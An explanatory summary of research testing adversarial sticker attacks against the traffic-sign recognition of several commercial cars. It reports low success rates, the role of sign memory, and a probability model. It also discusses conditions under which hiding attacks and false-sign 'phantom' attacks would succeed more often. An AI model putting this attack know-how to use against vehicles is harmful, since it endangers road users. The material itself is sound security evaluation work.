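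The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests, including Eykholt and colleagues' version for detectors. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three and confirmed that their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models the original papers had used. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the researchers made the stickers using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks on two detectors gave six attacks for each combination of car and sign.

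The researchers drove each car towards the signs three times per attack, at 5 miles per hour, on the sunlit roof of a parking structure. The cars displayed every unaltered sign.

| Car | Sign | Remembers signs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

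Only 2 of the 30 attacks (6.67%) worked, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successful attacks worked in all three runs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested one model from each of four brands.

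They suggest that a major reason for the low success rate may be a memory feature, which keeps a sign registered after the car stops seeing it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

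If the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds in each with probability f, independently of the others, then

hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ, and a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.9 and m = 5, hiding succeeds in 59% of approaches. A false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time at each moment is detected at least once in 41% of approaches.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to attacks on public models. Even when the attacker knew the model, the three hiding attacks had average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% per frame, but only 7%, 45% and 5% over a whole approach. With unknown models, the average was 39% per frame and 13% over a whole approach. The whole-approach rates were calculated, not measured in road tests, and assume that failures at different moments are independent. If an attack tends to work throughout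 one approach and fail throughout another, the true rates are higher.

The memory feature does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted all six, while the only car that the stickers fooled did remember signs. The detectors in the cars may have recognised most of the altered signs. To test this, an evaluator could adapt the memory experiment by showing an altered sign to a stationary car at one distance, hiding it and driving past. If the car then displayed the sign, its detector must have recognised it at that distance.

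### Weak attacks or robust cars?

The evidence supports the view that published success rates from laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. Hand-cropped photographs, lenient rules for what counts as a missed detection, short distances and averaging over single frames all raise the reported figure. A patch that works in half the frames as a car approaches may never stop the car from displaying the sign. A driver who encounters one of these published stickers on a road today is therefore probably at much less risk than the original papers suggest.

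These results don't show that the cars are robust, because the attackers had no access to the cars' models and did not adapt their stickers to the cars' responses. Even in digital tests, patches made on another model are often much weaker than those found by a random search that can query the target. A similar search against a car would be much slower, which gives the car some protection but doesn't mean its detector would resist every patch.

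A commercial system can also be more vulnerable than public models. One of the attacks that fooled Car 2 every time had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

The test conditions may also have favoured the cars, because the low speed needed for safety gave them many more chances to recognise each sign. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, and at 30 miles per hour it takes about 2 seconds. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the attack a 24% chance of success at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one.

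Three runs per attack are also few, since a sticker that worked 30% of the time would fail in all three about a third of the time. The 84 failures in the 28 unsuccessful combinations make a high average success rate very unlikely, but they do not rule out occasional success for a particular sticker and car.

The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although their analysis found that memory makes false signs easier to create. For one published method, they calculated a 64% chance of making a false stop sign appear to an unknown model, compared with a 12% chance of hiding a real one. Jiang and colleagues also cite successful "phantom" attacks, which show a false object for a split second, on a Tesla and on a Mobileye driver-assistance system. The low success rate of hiding attacks therefore does not show that these cars would ignore a false sign.
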